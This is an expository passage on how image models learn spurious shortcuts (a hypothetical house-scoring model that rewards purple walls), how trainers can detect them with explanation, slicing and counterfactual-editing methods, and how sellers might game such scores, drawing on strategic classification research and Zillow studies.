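A further experiment used correlations already in the data. The researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned images that differed in how strongly camera settings correlated with subject. The network trained on the set with the strongest correlation was the most easily distracted by the type of camera and the worst at recognising objects. The sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

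These studies did not test house prices, but a price model built on an encoder could also use traces of the camera, even if a person saw no difference in quality between the photographs. Professional photographs are probably more common for expensive homes, so the type of camera may correlate with price. The Australian price model of Hossain and colleagues used CLIP, which belongs to the family of encoders most sensitive to these traces in the 2025 study, though the ten numbers the model kept from the photographs may not have preserved them.

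A trainer looking at the photographs would have no reason to suspect the camera. A saliency map wouldn't help much either, because the traces can be spread over the whole picture. One could test for this by photographing the same flats with a phone and a professional camera, from the same angle and in the same light, and comparing the estimated prices.

### Has more training data reduced the problem?

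More varied data should weaken a local correlation. If a trainer adds sales from fifty other cities to those from the developer's city, most purple walls in the data will probably be in ordinary homes, and their link with price will fade. But expensive homes are probably more likely to have professional photographs in most of those cities too, so the link between professional photographs and price would remain.

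The evidence that scale and variety help is mostly indirect. In Zech and colleagues' study, a network trained on two hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained on one hospital each. With only 39 cases, this difference could be due to chance. On the generated pictures of umbrellas and similar objects, GPT-4o scored twice as high as GPT-4o mini, presumably a smaller model. GPT-4o scored 36 points lower on these pictures than on ordinary questions, while GPT-4o mini scored 50 points lower. In the experiment with captioned images, the network trained on the set with the weakest correlation recognised objects best.

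Other comparisons had the opposite result. Combining data from two hospitals also created the shortcut that inflated the score at those hospitals to 0.931. Encoders trained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet were more sensitive to camera and processing traces than encoders trained on the standard thousand classes. Stojnić and colleagues attribute this to a slightly stronger correlation between JPEG settings and subject in the larger version, although the training methods also differed a little. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts in models that read X-rays.

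Model size has no consistent effect either. The larger Llama did better than the smaller one on ordinary questions but worse on the misleading pictures, while the two Qwen models scored almost the same on those pictures. A large model's ability to memorise exceptions, discussed earlier, could explain the Llama result, but so could chance or differences in training. DeGrave and colleagues found that two simpler models lost as much accuracy on outside data as the large network.

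Larger and more varied training data has therefore probably reduced the problem and changed which shortcuts remain. It weakens coincidences that hold in only one place, but preserves cues that are right almost everywhere, such as umbrellas as a sign of rain, which fail only in unusual pictures. It also preserves cues too faint for people to notice. The evidence for the reduction is weaker than the evidence for the remaining shortcuts, because none of these studies tracks one shortcut across models trained on increasing amounts of data.

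A trainer with 10,000 rated houses also can't rely on pretraining to prevent shortcuts. Nearly all the networks in the camera-trap, Waterbirds, pneumonia and COVID-19 experiments were pretrained on ImageNet, and they still picked up the correlations in the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning. Today's models start from far more data, but fine-tuning one on sales from the developer's city could still teach it the purple-wall rule.

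## Why do trainers fail to notice?

Suppose 200 of 10,000 rated listings show purple walls, and raters gave 180 of those houses a high rating and 20 a low one. A model that gives every purple-walled house a high rating is wrong about 20 houses, which lowers its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. A random test sample of 1,000 listings will contain about two of those 20 houses on average, with a 12% chance of containing none. If the model is about 90% accurate, chance will typically move its score on such a sample by about one percentage point, so a loss of 0.2 points is too small to detect.

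The purple rule may not even reduce accuracy. If a model that judged the same 200 houses by their kitchens got 30 wrong, switching to the purple rule would raise accuracy by 0.1 points.

A larger test sample from the same source would not help. Of 100,000 such listings, about 2,000 would have purple walls and 1,800 of those would have high ratings, so the test would confirm the rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give an example with text. They trained two classifiers to tell posts in an atheism discussion group from posts in a Christian one. The first learned from the original posts, including headers and author names that happened to identify the group, and the second from a version with many of these giveaways removed. On held-out posts, the first classifier was 94.0% accurate and the second 88.6%. On 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, the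 first was 57.3% accurate and the second 69.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

A trainer who relied on the held-out test would therefore have chosen the worse classifier. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with this flaw. In an earlier study, participants even looked through many of a classifier's mistakes on these posts without noticing the problem.

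### Equal test scores, different models

Two models can also have the same held-out score and behave very differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Which model the trainer gets may depend on the random seed, a number that determines chance choices such as the starting weights.

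Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger network pretrained on more data (300 million images) did better on all the tests, but the standard deviation across its copies was still 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

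These results show that models with the same test score can behave quite differently, but not that they differ in their reliance on spurious correlations, since pixelation is not one. The same researchers found more direct evidence of this in language models, whose reliance on gender stereotypes varied substantially with the random seed.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the most accurate model for the training source has to use the incidental feature. The earlier example with two noisy cues was structural, so retraining with a new seed would produce the same weights. If kitchens alone predicted the ratings as well as purple did, the data would not determine whether the model used wall colour, and one seed might produce a model that used it and another a model that ignored it.

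A trainer can investigate this by training five models with different seeds and repainting the walls in some test photographs. If only some of the models change their scores, the training procedure is underspecified. If all five respond the same way, purple may improve the predictions, or it may just be easier to learn, because training favors simple features regardless of the seed.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

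Test scores can hide a shortcut, so a trainer might examine individual decisions instead. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether this helps, using LIME, a method that hides patches of an image. Wan and Lindenthal later applied the same method to houses in Cambridge.

For the test, the researchers deliberately built a bad classifier. They trained a simple classifier on the output of an early layer of an existing image network, using 20 photographs chosen by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

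Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations showing which patches had mattered, and answered again.

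| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since 25 of 27 is a large increase from 12. But everyone answered the same questions twice about the same photographs, and no comparison group did so without explanations. The students also never saw a classifier without the flaw, so trust could have dropped partly because explanations make people suspicious of any classifier. Because the researchers planted the flaw, the experiment is not evidence that classifiers trained on ordinary photographs of wolves rely on snow.

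The students also had an easier task than the trainer of the house model. Their ten photographs included both kinds of exception, and nearly half of the students had thought of snow before seeing any explanation. Only 20 of the 10,000 listings are exceptions to the purple rule, so a random sample of ten would include one about 2% of the time.

### When nobody suspects the feature

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the user does not know which feature to look for. The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images for a single class: a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds.

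To check whether a model relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. They called the model spurious if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the class with the planted signal, and normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every combination of signal and class. They then compared the explanations that the two kinds of model produced.

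Saliency maps show which regions of an image most affected a model's output. They highlighted the tag when a spurious model received an image containing it, but they often highlighted it for normal models too. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag. For dog breeds, the simplest type of saliency map averaged 0.71 for spurious models and 0.76 for normal ones, so a user would have had at least as much reason to suspect the models that ignored the tag. None of the maps reliably revealed the blurred background.

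In a further experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals and did not warn the others. Each person saw either no explanations or one of three kinds:

- saliency maps
- a ranking of the training images that had most influenced the answer
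- scores from a method called TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user has defined

| Median rating of the spurious model | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been warned, and that only TCAV worked for those who had. The medians support a slightly milder conclusion. When people who had not been warned saw saliency maps or TCAV scores, their median rating was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the spurious one, so these explanations did make them less keen on the spurious model. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a trainer who felt neutral about a model might well release it.

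*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations. It compares explanations from models that rely on a spurious signal with explanations from models that don't. This is a sensible way to rate explanation methods, but the trainer of the house model has no clean model for comparison.

Purple walls are so rare that a trainer who looks at saliency maps for 20 random listings has a two-thirds chance of seeing none. The maps also mark a region without showing whether its colour, texture or shape mattered, a limitation they share with the Cambridge test.

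A map that highlights window frames raises even less suspicion, because a trainer expects a good model to use them. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues warn in *Domino* (2022) that inspecting such maps by hand is slow and prone to confirmation bias. The snow was easy to recognise as a flaw partly because nobody thinks snow makes an animal a wolf.

### Grouping the explanations

A trainer who has no particular feature in mind can use a program to look for patterns across thousands of explanations. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues did this with a public collection of 9,963 photographs in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). About a fifth of the collection's horse pictures carried a tag naming their source, which had not been planted as an experiment. According to the researchers, nobody had noticed that the tag appeared mainly on horse pictures.

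An older type of image classifier had learned to recognise horses by a tag that appeared in the horse pictures. When researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier became much less confident, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same collection, with the same correlation between tag and horse, relied on the horse and rider instead, and removing the tag hardly affected it.

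The researchers first found the tag by looking at individual maps. They then developed a method called SpRAy to search a whole collection:

1. For each picture, the program calculates a relevance map by dividing the model's output among the pixels, working backwards through the layers.
2. It shrinks all the maps to the same small size.
3. It groups maps that highlight similar areas, using a technique called spectral clustering.
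4. It measures how clearly the groups separate, and a person inspects those that stand out.

For horses, SpRAy found four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the source tag in the remaining two, one with upright pictures and the other with wide ones.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected the maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network required square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers. This is good evidence that clustering can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, though a single discovery doesn't show how many others the method missed.

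SpRAy requires access to the model's internal calculations and someone to interpret the groups. It works best when the shortcut stays in one place, because the maps show which regions affected the output but not what those regions contained. The tag formed two groups only because its position depended on the shape of the picture. Purple walls can be anywhere in a listing photograph, and a map that highlights a purple wall looks the same as one that highlights a white wall. *VISLIX* (2025) describes a later tool, AttributionScanner, that groups pictures by their content and gives more weight to the regions that affected the output. In principle, it could group pictures with purple walls together wherever the walls appear.

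### Searching for groups with many errors

Trainers can also search for slices, which are groups of similar pictures that the model often gets wrong. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes the usual steps. A program turns each picture into a list of numbers, sometimes shortens the lists, groups similar pictures and ranks the groups by how badly the model does on them. The trainer needs labelled pictures that the model has not trained on because, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out, a deep network fits its training data almost perfectly and leaves few errors to group.

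Eyuboglu and colleagues' version, Domino, uses an encoder that handles both pictures and text, so it can also suggest a description for each group. They tested it on 1,235 cases where they already knew of a group the model got wrong. Domino identified the group in only 36% of the cases, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

A person still has to work out what the pictures in a group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 groups found by Domino and a similar program, and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. The researchers then checked each description on new pictures that matched it. Descriptions based on these groups were correct more often than descriptions based on a random selection of errors. But different people often described the same group differently, and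 a description that fitted more of the pictures in a group was no more likely to be correct.

A program that searches for a model's errors chooses pictures partly because the model misjudged them. It may find 20 misjudged houses that all have bay windows, even if the model judges hundreds of other houses with bay windows correctly. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats these searches as a source of hypotheses, which the trainer should test on a full set of examples.

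The search could miss the purple rule. The model gets 20 of the 200 purple-walled houses wrong, an error rate of 10%. If it gets 15% of the other houses wrong, it will appear to do better on purple-walled houses than on the rest. Searching only among low-rated houses would help, because the model gets every low-rated purple-walled house wrong, but a test sample of 1,000 contains only about two of them. And if purple-walled houses have high ratings because raters like purple, the model's bonus for purple walls agrees with the labels, so the search has no errors to find.

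### Editing the photographs

Counterfactual edits avoid several of these problems. A trainer who repaints the walls purple in 200 photographs has 200 purple-walled houses to test, however rare they were in the original data. The trainer doesn't need new labels, because the test is whether the score changes when only the paint does. It therefore works even when the raters, like the model, score purple houses higher. D'Amour and colleagues call such tests contrastive evaluations, and note that they can isolate a tendency that an average score would hide. Adebayo and colleagues also used edits to establish which of their models relied on spurious correlations before judging any explanations.

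The trainer normally has to name a feature before testing it with an image generator. The generator can repaint walls or replace window frames on request, but the trainer won't learn that the model responds to fruit bowls if nobody asks for one. The trainer can instead give a more general instruction, as Cherep and colleagues did when they asked for more appealing houses, and then look for changes that recur. This can suggest features that nobody had listed, but only if the generator happens to change them.

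Edits can also mislead trainers because the generator may produce a combination that never occurs in real listings, such as fresh purple paint above a rotten skirting board. A change in the score may then reflect how the model handles unusual images. Even a perfect edit shows only that the model responds to a feature, and the trainer still has to decide whether it should.

### Several shortcuts for one suspect

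*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for cases where one incidental feature affects different pictures in different ways. Despite the word "discovery" in the title, the user has to name the suspected feature in advance. The method then finds where in the pictures the model seems to use evidence connected with that feature.

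The method compares three models. The first is the model under examination. The second learns the same task from data in which the suspected feature is about equally common for each label, which makes the feature less useful as a shortcut. The third learns to predict the feature itself. If the first model rates houses and the suspected feature is purple walls, the third would detect purple walls.

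The program divides each picture into a grid and ranks the squares by how much they affected each model's answer. It then removes from the original model's and the detector's rankings the part that the balanced model's ranking can predict. If what remains of the two rankings agrees, the original model is probably using evidence connected with purple walls, and the squares that contribute most to the agreement show where that evidence is. Finally, the program sorts pictures with similar patterns into groups, usually eight.

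To test this, the researchers planted a strong correlation in each of five training sets: faces, birds, chest X-rays, tissue samples and skin lesions. In one group of faces, the task was to recognise blond hair and the suspected feature was sex. The ten pictures that best matched the group's pattern were mostly of men, mostly blond, and the model had misclassified nine of them. Across the five collections, the fifth of the pictures that the method rated riskiest contained considerably more than a fifth of the errors.

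A trainer with 10,000 listings could not easily use this method for purple walls, because the balanced data need low-rated purple houses and there are only 20. With 20 houses for each combination of rating and wall colour, the balanced set would have 80 listings. The smallest combination in the researchers' balanced sets had 992 pictures. The researchers also found that suppressing the suspected regions did not reliably help with tissue samples and skin lesions, where the cue may be a difference in staining, colour or texture across the whole image. The warm tint of an expensive camera would be a similar problem.

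Achara and colleagues suggest searching for failing groups to identify suspected shortcuts, then running their method on each one. This is reasonable, but the method would never test a shortcut that the search missed.

### An audit of the house model

A trainer can combine these methods to audit a model that scores houses from 1 to 10. The numbers in this example are invented. It makes sense to list what should and shouldn't affect the score before looking at any saliency maps, because almost any object can seem reasonable once a map highlights it. The list might include wall colour, window frames, furniture, time of day and type of camera. Estate agents and a few of the raters could add to it.

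The trainer then counts how often each feature occurs with high and low ratings. This doesn't require looking through all 10,000 listings, because CLIP can rank the pictures by how well they match a phrase such as "a room with purple walls", and the trainer can confirm the best matches by hand. Johnson and colleagues used this method to check their participants' descriptions. Of the 200 purple-walled houses, 180 have high ratings, compared with about half of the others. This establishes the correlation, but not that the model uses it.

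To see how the model treats the 20 low-rated purple houses, the trainer needs scores from models that were not trained on them. The trainer can divide the listings into ten parts and train ten models, leaving out a different part each time. Suppose these models give high scores to 15 of the 20 houses, but to only 10% of other low-rated houses. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate among low-rated purple houses is about 53% to 89%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The houses may still have something else in common, such as new kitchens, that raised the models' scores but not the raters'.

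The next step is therefore to edit photographs of 200 white-walled houses. The trainer repaints the walls purple in one copy of each photograph, green in another and, as a control, white in a third.

| Version of the photographs | Average score | Difference from white repaint |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | +0.1 |
| Repainted white | 5.9 | 0 |
| Repainted green | 6.0 | +0.1 |
| Repainted purple | 6.4 | +0.5 |

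Purple raises the score by half a point. Green has only a small effect, which suggests that the model doesn't simply give higher scores to coloured walls. If the effect of purple varies between houses with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the average is 1/√200, or about 0.07, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. Repainting some of the real purple walls white would test whether removing purple lowers the score.

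Showing the edited photographs to new raters would help locate the cause. If the raters also add half a point for purple, the model is predicting ratings correctly, and whether that is a fault depends on how the trainer wants to use the score. If they don't, the model's bonus probably comes from how the photographs were collected or from training itself.

Window frames need a more careful test, because a valuer might also give some credit for new ones. The trainer could add new frames to pictures of both sound houses and houses with visible damp. Suppose the model adds 0.4 points in both cases, while raters add 0.4 for the sound houses and nothing for the damp ones. The model is then adding a fixed bonus for new frames, regardless of what else the picture shows about the house. Testing only sound houses would have shown no difference between the model and the raters.

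To find features that are not on the list, the trainer can group the saliency maps and look for groups with many errors. A pattern found this way may not affect the scores, so the trainer has to check it by editing the photographs. For example, if one group consists mostly of rooms with lamps switched on, the trainer can edit copies of those photographs so that the lamps are off and compare the scores.

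The trainer can also plant shortcuts, as Adebayo and colleagues did, to estimate how many the search misses. A colleague secretly adds a small object, such as a vase on the windowsill, to photographs of high-rated houses and trains a copy of the model on them. The colleague edits photographs to confirm that the copy relies on the vase, and the trainer then tries to find the shortcut without being told what it is. If the trainer finds only two of five planted shortcuts, the search has probably missed real ones too. The proportion is only a rough guide, because a vase may be easier to spot than a tint left by the camera.

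## How could a seller use such a feature to climb a ranking?

If a property website sorts its listings by a score that includes half a point for purple walls, an owner who notices that purple flats rank above similar flats can paint their own walls purple to move up. They don't need to understand the model. Raising a score without raising the quality it is supposed to measure is called *gaming*.

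### What sellers can learn from the scores

*Visual attractiveness scoring system* (Ulammandakh, 2022), a patent held by Airbnb, describes a program that sorts a listing's photographs by type of room and scores each one with a model trained for that type. It then averages the scores within each type and across types. In the patent's example, the living room gets 0.70, the kitchen 0.66, the bedroom 0.51, the exterior 0.50 and the bathroom 0.47, so the listing gets 0.57. The suggested uses include personalised search results and advice to hosts on prices. The patent describes a design, so it doesn't show that Airbnb ranks homes this way.

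One version of the model is trained on past listings with many professional photographs and luxury features, so it could easily fail to distinguish the two, as Trulia's image-quality model might have. Hosts would have good reason to care about their scores. According to the patent, listings that score above 80 out of 100 have four times the lifetime value of those that score below 10, although better homes presumably account for much of that gap.

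The program also suggests an order for each host's photographs. It orders pictures of the same type of room by visual score alone, so a host who uploads three pictures of the living room learns which one the model scores highest. On other websites, sellers may see only their position in the results or a published price estimate.

A seller can learn more by comparing many listings. Suppose they compare 50 purple-walled flats with 50 similar flats in other colours, and scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. Chance typically moves the difference between the two averages by about 0.2 points, so the seller would usually notice a half-point bonus for purple. They could still be fooled by a spurious correlation, since the purple flats may score well because of their new kitchens.

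Keeping the formula secret offers limited protection. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that outsiders can often learn about a rule from its decisions. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) adds that secrecy gives insiders an advantage over everybody else. An estate agency with hundreds of listings can see how scores respond to far more photographs than most private sellers can, since they have only one home to sell.

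### Real paint, digital paint and invisible changes

The seller can paint the real wall purple. The photograph is then accurate, and a buyer who visits will find a purple room, but the flat is no better than before.

Painting the wall only in the photograph is cheaper. The model receives much the same picture, but the visitor finds white walls. Sellers can also add false claims to a picture. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that use websites, includes an example with three packs of Diet Pepsi. The researchers added invented bestseller badges to the image of the pack that a GPT-5 agent had chosen least often, and left the text, ratings and page layout unchanged. Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" only for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules, which would cover the real paint but not the digital paint or the badges.

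The seller could also change the photograph in ways people cannot see. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million brightness values, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose that raising any one value by one step changes the score by a millionth of a point, up for some values and down for others. If the seller moves every value one step in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by three points, but the picture looks the same.

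Invisible changes require much more knowledge of the model than paint does, because the seller has to know which way to change each pixel. Unlike paint, they don't depend on a correlation that anyone could find by looking at the training photographs. Purple paint might work on several companies' models if they all learned from sales in the developer's city.

### A game between the platform and the seller

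Economists and computer scientists study this situation as *strategic classification*, in which people change their features in response to a known decision rule. Hardt and colleagues illustrate it with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books in the home could help predict which applicants will succeed. But if a school used that number to choose students, parents could buy books that nobody reads to improve their child's chances.

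They model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. Contestant sees the rule and may change his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he makes a change that gets him accepted only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

Suppose admission is worth $1,000 to a family, books cost $10 each, and the school wants families that already own more than 200. If the school requires 201 books, every family with at least 102 will buy the rest. If it requires 300, a family with 201 books will spend $990 on the missing 99, but a family with 200 would have to spend $1,000 and would gain nothing. The school then admits exactly the families it wanted, but many of them must buy books they don't need.

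*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls such costs the social burden, and warns that a more cautious rule can raise the threshold for honest people who deserve to pass. Similarly, if a property website required more purple before giving any credit for it, owners of good purple flats would have to buy more paint to keep their places in the ranking.

Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently get close to the best possible accuracy when costs work as they do for books, where each extra book has a price. For some other kinds of cost, even finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable. They tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. With only a small amount of gaming, it was more accurate than a standard classifier, even when the assumed costs were wrong.

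### Is the seller gaming or improving?

In that game, every change a contestant makes is a problem for Jury. Kleinberg and Raghavan object that people can also raise their scores by doing what the evaluator wants. A student can raise a test score by studying or by cheating, and a good grading scheme makes studying the better use of time.

Their example is a review website that ranks restaurants by both their ratings and their number of visitors. An owner can pay for fake reviews or pay people to visit, but better food raises both measures. Suppose that $1,000 adds 10 points to the ratings if spent on fake reviews, 10 points to the visitor measure if spent on paid visits, and 7 points to each measure if spent on food. If the website ranks by ratings alone, fake reviews raise the restaurant's score most. If it averages the two measures, food adds 7 points and either kind of cheating adds only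 5.

This remedy would fail if better food added only 4 points to each measure, because the owner could split the $1,000 between reviews and visits and gain 5 points on each. The owner would then do better by cheating under any rule that gives credit for higher measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can encourage the desired effort exactly when people have no such way to gain more by switching to other actions. When a suitable rule exists, a weighted sum of the measures is enough. Their model assumes that people know the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops this assumption, so it describes house sellers better.

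There may be no rule that works for kitchens. New cupboard doors on rotten units cost much less than a new kitchen and can look the same in a photograph. When they do, a score based only on photographs can't make the real repair the better investment. Purple paint is easier to deal with, because the platform could stop giving credit for wall colour without discouraging repairs.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference between gaming and improvement by cause and effect. Gaming changes the prediction but not the true label, while improvement changes both. To judge a whole rule, they calculate

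improvement = average true label after people respond − average true label before

and say that the rule encourages improvement if the result is positive. Suppose an employer favours programmers who contribute to public software projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages improvement. If good programmers simply contribute more, extra contributions raise the score and leave the skill unchanged.

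A rule can encourage improvement even if it uses only a feature that has no effect on quality. Suppose a decorator has to strip damp plaster before painting, and curing the damp at the same time costs little extra. A bonus for fresh purple walls might then lead owners to cure their damp. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example of this, and show that the result depends on what each combination of changes costs. They also prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the label, which can't be done from the correlation between purple walls and high ratings alone.

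The choice of label determines both whether wall colour is incidental and whether repainting counts as gaming. Miller and colleagues note that what counts as gaming usually reflects the point of view of whoever runs the system. A seller who thinks the score is unfair might see repainting as a legitimate way to regain some control.

Sellers just below a platform's threshold are the most tempted to manipulate their ranking. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) compares a cheap manipulation that may fail with an expensive improvement that works. In its model, people close to the threshold choose the manipulation, and nobody chooses the improvement if it is expensive enough. An owner whose flat is just off the first page of results is therefore more likely to repaint than to install a new kitchen.

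### What happens if half the sellers paint?

In the earlier model with two cues, the best weights were 1/6 (0.17) on the visible condition of the kitchen and 2/3 (0.67) on the amount of purple. One more unit of purple therefore adds 0.67 to a house's score, while a renovation that raises only the kitchen cue by one unit adds 0.17.

Suppose that half the sellers, regardless of house quality, add 4 units of purple. Each gains 2.67 points. A house without extra paint would have to be 3.2 standard deviations better than average to match the typical score of an average house with it. If quality follows a normal distribution, only about one house in 1,500 is that good. A random house with extra paint outranks a random house without it about 98% of the time.

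The sellers who painted move above those who didn't, including owners of excellent houses. Buyers are also worse off, because the top-ranked houses are now mostly ones with extra paint, whatever their quality.

The trainer then collects new ratings and retrains the model. The extra paint is unrelated to quality, so it adds 4² × ½ × ½ = 4 to the noise variance of the purple cue, raising it from 0.25 to 4.25.

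| | Before painting | After painting and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the kitchen | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Weight on purple | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Gain from 4 units of purple | 2.67 | 0.42 |
| Mean squared error | 0.17 | 0.45 |

Retraining removes most of the reward for painting, but a house with extra paint still outranks one without it 66% of the time. The retrained model is also much less accurate than the original, and only slightly more accurate than a model that uses the kitchen alone (error 0.50).

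If every seller added 4 units of purple, retraining would leave the weight at 0.67, because adding the same amount to every house doesn't change how purple varies with quality. The ranking would stay the same even though every seller had paid for paint, but any seller who refused to paint would fall 2.67 points behind.

These figures are for a linear model. A more flexible one might detect that the houses now form two clusters, one much more purple than the other, and partly correct for the extra paint. The calculation also assumes that the new ratings measure quality as accurately as the old ones did. If the labels were sale prices, the model's estimates might influence them.

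### Do sellers respond to an estimate?

The property website Zillow publishes an estimated value, called the Zestimate, for most homes. In *Human-Algorithm Interactions* (2022), Fu, Jin and Liu followed about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh for two years. They found that a 1% rise in a home's estimate before listing led its owner to ask for 0.66% more.

An owner might ask for more because of something about the house that the researchers couldn't see. The researchers therefore used only the variation in each estimate that came from comparable homes in other neighbourhoods. Zillow had rarely shown these homes on the house's page, so the owner had probably not considered them. The method depends on that assumption, but it provides much better evidence than the plain correlation.

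If owners elsewhere respond in the same way, the purple-wall rule could lead to sale prices that support it. A £20,000 bonus raises the estimate for a £400,000 flat by 5%, so the owner asks for about 3.3%, or £13,200, more. Fu and colleagues also found that, for a given asking price, a 1% higher estimate went with a 0.26% higher sale price. Flats with purple walls might then sell for more, and a trainer who used the new sale prices as labels would find that the rule still worked.

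The study also found limits to this kind of feedback. Zillow hides its estimate when the uncertainty is large, and people pay less attention to an estimate when estimates for similar homes have been far from the actual prices. The study found no sign that the estimates prolonged the market shock at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

None of this shows that owners try to manipulate the estimate. The researchers did not collect photographs, so they could not have detected purple paint. Owners control one of the estimate's inputs, the asking price, but it seems to have little effect. A 1% higher asking price went with a 0.574% higher estimate among homes recorded the day before they went on sale, and a 0.599% higher estimate among those recorded the day after.

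An owner can also profit from a model's mistakes without changing anything. Zillow used to buy homes, and lost about half a billion dollars doing so in the second half of 2021. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had once advised the company, suggested an explanation in a GeekWire commentary: owners know things that are missing from the model's data, such as a bad smell, so they reject offers that are too low and accept offers that are too high. Suppose offers are right on average, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%. If owners know the true value and accept only offers above it, the company overpays by 4% on average.

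Etzioni had no inside information, and he also blames a cooling market. But his argument shows how a shortcut could be expensive even if nobody exploits it deliberately. The owner of a run-down flat that happens to have purple walls would gladly accept an offer £20,000 too high.

### Attacks on rankings that use images

*Adversarial Item Promotion* (Liu and Larson, 2020) demonstrates how dishonest merchants can create product images that move their products up a list of recommendations. The systems it studies use images because a new product has no purchase history, which leaves little else to rank it by. This is called the *cold-start problem*. Houses always have a version of it, because each one sells rarely and no two are the same.

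*Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023) describes Liu and Larson's work as the first to attack the ranking itself. Earlier attacks tried to make a system mistake one category of product for another, such as a sock for a shoe, which doesn't directly change a product's place in the ranking.

An attacker doesn't necessarily need to see the model's weights. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) tested attacks without that access, using very small changes to the images. The attacks worked better when the attacker knew one item from the targeted users' history. This suggests that partial knowledge helps, as it would for a seller who can see some scores but not the formula.

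These experiments show that changing only a product's image can move it up a ranking, but they don't show how often merchants do this. They also used small changes to pixels, which are different from painting a wall. A model that ignored wall colour could still be vulnerable to those pixel changes, so removing the purple-wall rule would not fix that vulnerability.

### Photographs altered for buyers

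Sellers alter photographs of houses. *Your Dream House Might Be a Fantasy* (Wagner, 2025) describes a Detroit house whose Zillow pictures had been extensively altered with AI. They showed a clean, freshly painted exterior, while Google Street View showed chipped paint, old aluminium windows and a roof with a differently shaped dormer.

It is hard to say how common this is. Tangermann's *Landlords Are Using AI to Make Photos of Nasty Apartments Look Clean* quotes an official of the National Association of Realtors who says that 80% to 90% of his conference audiences raise their hands when he asks who uses AI. But they may use it for things other than altering photographs, and people who attend such talks may be unusually interested in AI. The incentive is clearer. Another person in the article compares paying $500 and waiting four days for someone to add furniture to a photograph with doing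 it in ChatGPT for free in 45 seconds.

These pictures are mainly meant to deceive buyers, or at least to attract them. Neither article describes a seller who altered a picture to raise a model's score.

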